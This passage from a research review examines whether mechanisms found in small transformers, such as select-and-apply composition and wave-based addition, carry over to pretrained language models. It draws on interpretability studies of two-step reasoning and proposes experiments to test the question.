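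Researchers often analyze such a network by keeping only the main directions in its activations. Friedman and colleagues simplified one this way, reducing the second layer's keys and queries from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect. Another simplification, which gave all attention to the highest-scoring position, matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate.

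Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between simplified and original models in four-layer transformers trained on Java code. In one case, they simplified a head that seemed to be an induction head. When predicting repeated names, the simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in unfamiliar languages. They note that they simplified only one component at a time and that larger models may behave differently.

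Later work supports the warning. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason for the gaps. In one small network, keeping only the two main directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, discusses the same concern for transcoders, which are simpler replacements for parts of a network that may match a component's output but calculate it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the replacement turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of shallow ones.

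Standard scores may not detect such errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that one circuit can reproduce a network's output more faithfully than another but do worse on held-out behaviour. In one set of such cases, the more faithful circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a causal role were better predictors of whether a language model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly than features chosen without regard to cause. This suggests that explanations can carry over to new inputs if researchers test them causally. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the fidelity of stand-ins as an open problem.

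A separately trained one-layer network is even further removed from a 12-layer one than these stand-ins are from their originals, so agreement on in-order compositions is weak evidence that the two networks share a mechanism. Researchers should at least compare the networks' answers on out-of-order compositions, including which wrong digits they produce.

### Tests that could tell the mechanisms apart

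The studies fit the family view better than the transfer view, but much of the similarity between the models follows from what attention and MLP layers can do, so it adds little support for universality. To test universality, researchers need tasks that the architecture can solve in more than one way.

Researchers could start with the adder in *Assign and Add*. They could give every layer an MLP and train networks with two, four and eight layers, using ten seeds for each depth. They would run each network on "7 + 9" and on "b + 9" with b = 12, then replace the activity entering one MLP in the second run with the activity from the first. If the network uses a shared adder at that point, the answer should change from 21 to 16. They would repeat the test in the other direction and for every MLP. If plain numbers and variables depended on different MLPs in the deeper networks, the reuse found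 in the original two-layer network would result from its having only one MLP.

A second experiment could combine stored functions with functions defined in the prompt. In the task of Tang and colleagues, half of the functions would keep the same meaning throughout training and appear without an example. The other half would still need an example. Editing the place information at the output head would show whether both kinds of function use the same route. For chains of functions, the training data should include every function at every position but no sequence equivalent to a test sequence. If the same interventions then had the predicted effects in networks trained from different seeds, those networks would share a mechanism that was not simply a result of the architecture or a flaw in the test.

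## Whether pretrained language models compose in the same way

Ramesh and colleagues state the universality hypothesis for networks of different sizes trained on the same data. A pretrained language model differs from their one-layer transformer in size and data. If the two compose functions differently, the hypothesis could still be true, but it would be of little use to anyone who studies small networks to understand language models.

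The one-layer explanation applies to networks that write out every intermediate result, whereas the research on pretrained models discussed here mostly examines answers from a single forward pass. The select-and-apply scheme, in which attention layers select and MLP layers apply, could still carry over to pretrained models. So could the idea that a network computing G(F(x)) in one pass needs G to be available in a later layer than F.

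### Two routes to one answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave language models 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), including these four:

| x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| bogus | authentic (antonym) | auténtico (Spanish translation) |
| *Cape Fear* | Martin Scorsese (director) | 1942 (birth year) |
| Mount Rainier National Park | United States (country) | Washington, D.C. (capital) |
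| 922 | 1022 (add 100) | 2044 (double) |

Each prompt contained ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input. It didn't name f or g, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

The models often failed to compose two steps even when they could do each one separately. Depending on the task, the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the compositions for which it got both steps right. On the four tasks tested on a wider range of models, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Nearly all of the improvement came at smaller sizes, and there was none between 70 billion parameters and the largest model's 405 billion.

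To find out how the models produced their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and looked for the intermediate result. They measured its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it ranks first among the tokens, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. Each example's score is the highest reciprocal rank at any layer. Some tasks allow a second intermediate result. A model could also double 922 first and then add 200, so the researchers looked for 1844 as well as 1022.

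In 82% of the examples that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, the intermediate result was either one of the top two tokens (a score of at least 0.5) or outside the top ten (a score below 0.1). Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional and the second direct. Nearly all examples of translating an antonym into Spanish were compositional, while nearly all examples of going from a film to its director's birth year were direct. The pattern for adding a number and then doubling the result depended on whether the number was 10 or 100. The model was not much more accurate on tasks where more examples were compositional.

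The researchers also tested whether the models use the intermediate result. They took an activation from a run that translated one word's antonym into German, at the point where the antonym was easiest to read, and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. If later layers use the antonym, the output should shift towards the Spanish translation of the German run's antonym, which neither run would otherwise produce. On average, the score of this answer rose by 0.20, but the score of the German run's own answer rose by 0.24, and that of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The inserted activation removed the old intermediate result more reliably than it introduced the new one, and it also carried over part of the German task. On questions about products and companies, the effects were smaller, but they were still larger in compositional examples than in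 direct ones.

### How the embeddings predict the route

The geometry of the embeddings predicts which route a model takes. Let e(x) be the embedding of the input and u(y) the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score the answer y. A task is a translation, in the geometric sense, if there is one vector t such that

u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

for every example. In two dimensions, inputs at (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0) with answers at (3, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 1) fit perfectly with t = (3, 1). Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a network could solve such a task by adding t, without ever computing f(x).

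Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated t from 100 examples of each task and measured how well it predicted the rest. The models processed tasks more directly when t fit them better. Across the 12 tasks on which Llama 3 3B did well enough to be analyzed, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in how compositionally the model processed the examples. In four other models with up to 13 billion parameters, the figure was between 61% and 75%.

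This is a correlation across a dozen tasks, three of which begin with the same step. It fell to 30% when the researchers replaced the logit lens with another method of reading activations. They also represented each answer by its first token, which for a year like 1942 may be only some of the digits. A translation might therefore predict the decade of a director's birth from the film without identifying the director.

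Still, a single model seems to use different routes for tasks with the same formal structure, so whether it composes like a small network depends on the task. The direct route also may not be compositional generalization, since a model may have read about a film and its director's birth year in the same text. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether either route works for combinations absent from the training data.

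### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the compositional route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. To trace how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they graphed the features that contribute most to its answer, "Austin". Between Dallas and Austin they found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as replacing the intermediate string 385 in the digit example, and it shows that later layers use the intermediate result.

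*MicroLens* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento". Texas was readable at "Dallas" from about layer 7, but reached the last word of the prompt only at layer 23, three layers before Austin did. The replacement did not always work; in one variant, the model named a state instead of its capital.

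The early reading came from a newer method than the logit lens, and the logit lens did not detect Texas at that position until layer 22. Some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's direct examples may therefore contain an intermediate result that the logit lens misses. Their patching results suggest that the direct examples do differ from the others, but the direct route may be less common than their figures imply.

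*ADAG* (2026) provides further causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method sorts the features behind an answer into clusters and then steers each cluster to see how the answer changes. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave these probabilities:

| Cluster steered | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 53%, Oklahoma 22%, Atlanta 12% |
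| "capital city first token" | Texas 93%, Oklahoma 3% |
| "western state capitals" | Austin 97%, Texas 1% |

Steering the cluster for capitals left the model with the intermediate result, as if it had computed F(x) but not G(F(x)). Steering the Dallas cluster made the model less certain of the state. The model therefore represents the state and the function "capital of" separately enough for researchers to disrupt one without the other, as select-and-apply would predict. But we can't tell from the clusters whether attention fetches the function and an MLP layer applies it. Many texts mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, so the example is weak evidence of how a model handles combinations that weren't in its training data.

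### Running out of layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Hopping Too Late* that models fail at two-step questions because they finish the first step too late. They tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the intermediate result, or bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with part of the wording removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

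They read activations by inserting them into a different prompt, which leads the model to name and describe whatever the activation represents. When a model answered correctly, they could read the bridge entity at the word "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases. On average it first appeared between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, and at layer 27 of 80 in the largest. Several layers later, the answer appeared at the last word of the question.

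The final stage partly fits select-and-apply. In all six models, MLP layers made the correct answer the top token more often than attention layers did. But attention layers did so in 10% to 29% of cases, so they sometimes supply the answer as well as moving information.

The delay explanation depends on where a model stores its facts. If the layers that store who Lennon married come before the layer that identifies Lennon, the model can't use that fact. Ramesh and colleagues describe the same problem for F and G.

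Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer while the model processes the same question again. The information then passes through the earlier layers a second time. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of a model's wrong answers to questions for which it could recall both facts.

The success rate is generous because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and a few may work by chance. The researchers acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless one knows the right pair in advance.

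The timing also doesn't clearly support the explanation. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two. In three of the six, the difference was at most half a layer. Back-patching is therefore stronger evidence that later layers lack something than it is that the first step finishes late.

### Facts that later layers cannot use

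In a newer study, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the second step can fail even when the first finishes on time. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch, so their result is another explanation from a small network and not direct evidence about pretrained models.

The data consist of 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. Each fact links one entity to another through one of 200 relations. The network learned all 40,000 facts individually and also trained on 273,600 two-step questions. These questions used only 95% of the facts, the "practised" ones. The network never had to combine the remaining 5%, the "isolated" facts, with another fact in training.

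| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy of standard network | Accuracy with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard network could use an isolated fact as the first step but not as the second. It had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, and layers 6 to 8 then had to apply the second relation to it. But when the network was trained on an isolated fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact.

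An experiment that blocked attention supported this account. When Zhang and colleagues prevented the second relation's position from attending to the first relation's position in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Blocking the corresponding attention in the same layers hardly affected accuracy on single facts, for which the lower layers mattered most.

In the network with shared layers, the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so the upper half can use whatever the lower half learns. This explains the large improvement on isolated second facts. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because an appendix gives 60% instead of 84% for two isolated facts. Networks with shared layers also did fairly well when trained on natural-language questions, scoring 79% on a practised fact followed by an isolated one and 66% on two isolated facts.

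The step-by-step format has a similar advantage without changing the architecture, because the model uses all of its layers again for every step.

The result also suggests a different interpretation of back-patching. Sending an activation back to earlier layers could help because only those layers learned to look up the second fact, whether or not the first step happened late. Facts in pretrained models have not yet been shown to have the same asymmetry between first and second steps.

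### A prediction carried over from small networks

Ramesh and colleagues found that their networks represent functions and digits in orthogonal directions, so the two don't interfere. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a related prediction, that a model will fail to combine two concepts if it represents them in similar directions. They tested this in small transformers and then in pretrained models.

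For two concepts with vectors a and b, their measure of interference is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

I = |cos(a, b)| / 2.

It is 0 for perpendicular vectors, 0.25 for vectors at 60° and 0.5 for parallel ones. Some concepts need several vectors. For these, the general formula uses the vector that overlaps most with the others on average.

The small transformers learned to carry out commands such as "jump left twice" after seeing between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. They were less accurate on commands with more interference between their parts, and this held for network widths from 8 to 64 numbers.

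Lu and colleagues then used Khandelwal and Pavlick's two-step questions with Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave each model the two single questions, such as who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, and measured the angle between the activations at the last token of each. They first subtracted the average activation for each type of prompt, because otherwise the angle mainly reflected the type. The angle predicted which combined questions the model would get wrong, even though it was calculated without them. When the researchers grouped questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy in the Llama model was −0.86. Groups usually give stronger correlations than individual questions, but the measure also predicted individual failures better than the overall failure rate did.

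This principle from small networks made correct predictions about larger ones trained on different data, which supports the family view. It doesn't show that interference causes the failures. Models may represent unfamiliar facts less distinctly and also combine them less well, without the first causing the second. Reducing the overlap inside a model and checking whether it then answers correctly would test the causal claim. The measure also doesn't identify the circuit, since interference could affect either a compositional or a direct route.

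### Waves and heuristics in arithmetic

Addition offers a closer comparison, because researchers had already worked out how one-layer transformers use waves to add modulo a fixed number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that pretrained models use trigonometry too. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) instead describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each cover certain numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 promotes the tokens "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies it under two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

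The two accounts seem to contradict each other, but a neuron that follows such a rule can get its input from waves. Suppose that r is the result of a sum, between 0 and 99, and that a neuron receives

Σ cos(2πk(r − 5)/100),

where k runs from 1 to 20. All 20 waves peak at r = 5, so the total there is 20. It is 14.8 at 4 and 6, 3.8 at 3 and 7, and lower everywhere else. If the neuron is active only when the total exceeds 10, it responds to exactly the results 4, 5 and 6. Someone who examined the neuron's activity would see a rule about a range, while someone who examined its input would see trigonometry.

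The accounts are therefore compatible as descriptions of different parts of a model, as the matrix and coset explanations of the group networks were. They conflict only if each is meant to be complete. If a model first computes the sum with waves and its neurons then respond to the result, the trigonometric account explains why the heuristics work. But if many neurons respond to the two numbers without using the waves, the model has no single algorithm for addition, and the small networks are a poor guide to it.

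Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing the waves directly. In the example above, adding 1 to the first number turns wave k by k × 3.6°, so they could turn each of that number's waves by its angle and leave the other activations unchanged. If the neurons depend on the waves, the neuron that normally responds to results from 4 to 6 should respond when the correct results are 3 to 5, and the model's answers should rise by 1. Neurons that use other information should respond as before.

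Even a complete trigonometric explanation of ordinary addition would support universality for one operation, not for composition. The mechanism may also recur because waves represent numbers conveniently, and few other functions have such a convenient form.

### How large the tested models are

Biran and colleagues intervened on a two-step mechanism in LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model of known size discussed here in which researchers have done this. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Biran and colleagues note that other researchers had found a similar circuit in a small transformer trained on artificial data. LLaMA 3 70B has roughly 34,000 times as many weights as the blocks of Ramesh and colleagues' 12-layer network, which contain about 2 million.

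None of these experiments tests the full select-and-apply mechanism. Biran and colleagues looked for the order in which facts appear, and Lindsey and colleagues replaced one intermediate result. Both findings are consistent with a network that applies F and then G, but also with networks that select and store functions in quite different ways.

The size of LLaMA 3 70B is hard to compare with that of current frontier models because the developers of leading commercial models usually don't publish parameter counts. LLaMA 3 70B dates from 2024, more than two years ago. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested the 405-billion-parameter version, which is nearly six times larger, but they measured only its accuracy and did not analyze its mechanism.

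Another difference is that frontier models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This brings them closer to the step-by-step format, so the one-layer explanation may be more relevant to them. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison on two-step tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons this way, still failed on 18% of the compositions whose steps it could do separately, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. The two models may differ in other respects, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

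### Testing for a shared function

Researchers could test whether a language model stores a function once and reuses it, as the small networks do. They would first find the MLP neurons that an open model needs to complete "The capital of Texas is", then remove them and prompt the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model should fail on both prompts if it reuses the stored fact, but only on the first prompt if it goes directly from Dallas to Austin. As a control, they would remove the same number of neurons for unrelated facts.

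The attention-patching test suggested earlier for the 12-layer network could show how the model selects the function. The researchers would run the model on "the largest city of the state containing Dallas" and insert the output of its attention layers, one layer at a time, into the run that asks for the capital. If one layer carries the choice of function, patching that layer should change the answer from Austin to Houston, the largest city in Texas.

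The facts would have to be new to the model, since otherwise it might have memorized the combinations. Researchers could train it on invented facts and use some of them only individually, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If those facts worked as first steps but not as second steps, the explanation from the eight-layer network would hold for pretrained models too.

The experiments should cover several model sizes and both formats. In the step-by-step format, the model would first write that Dallas is in Texas and then name the capital. If the same interventions worked in this format at every size, the one-layer mechanism would be a good guide to how language models apply one function at a time. If they worked only in smaller models, researchers would need to study the larger ones directly.
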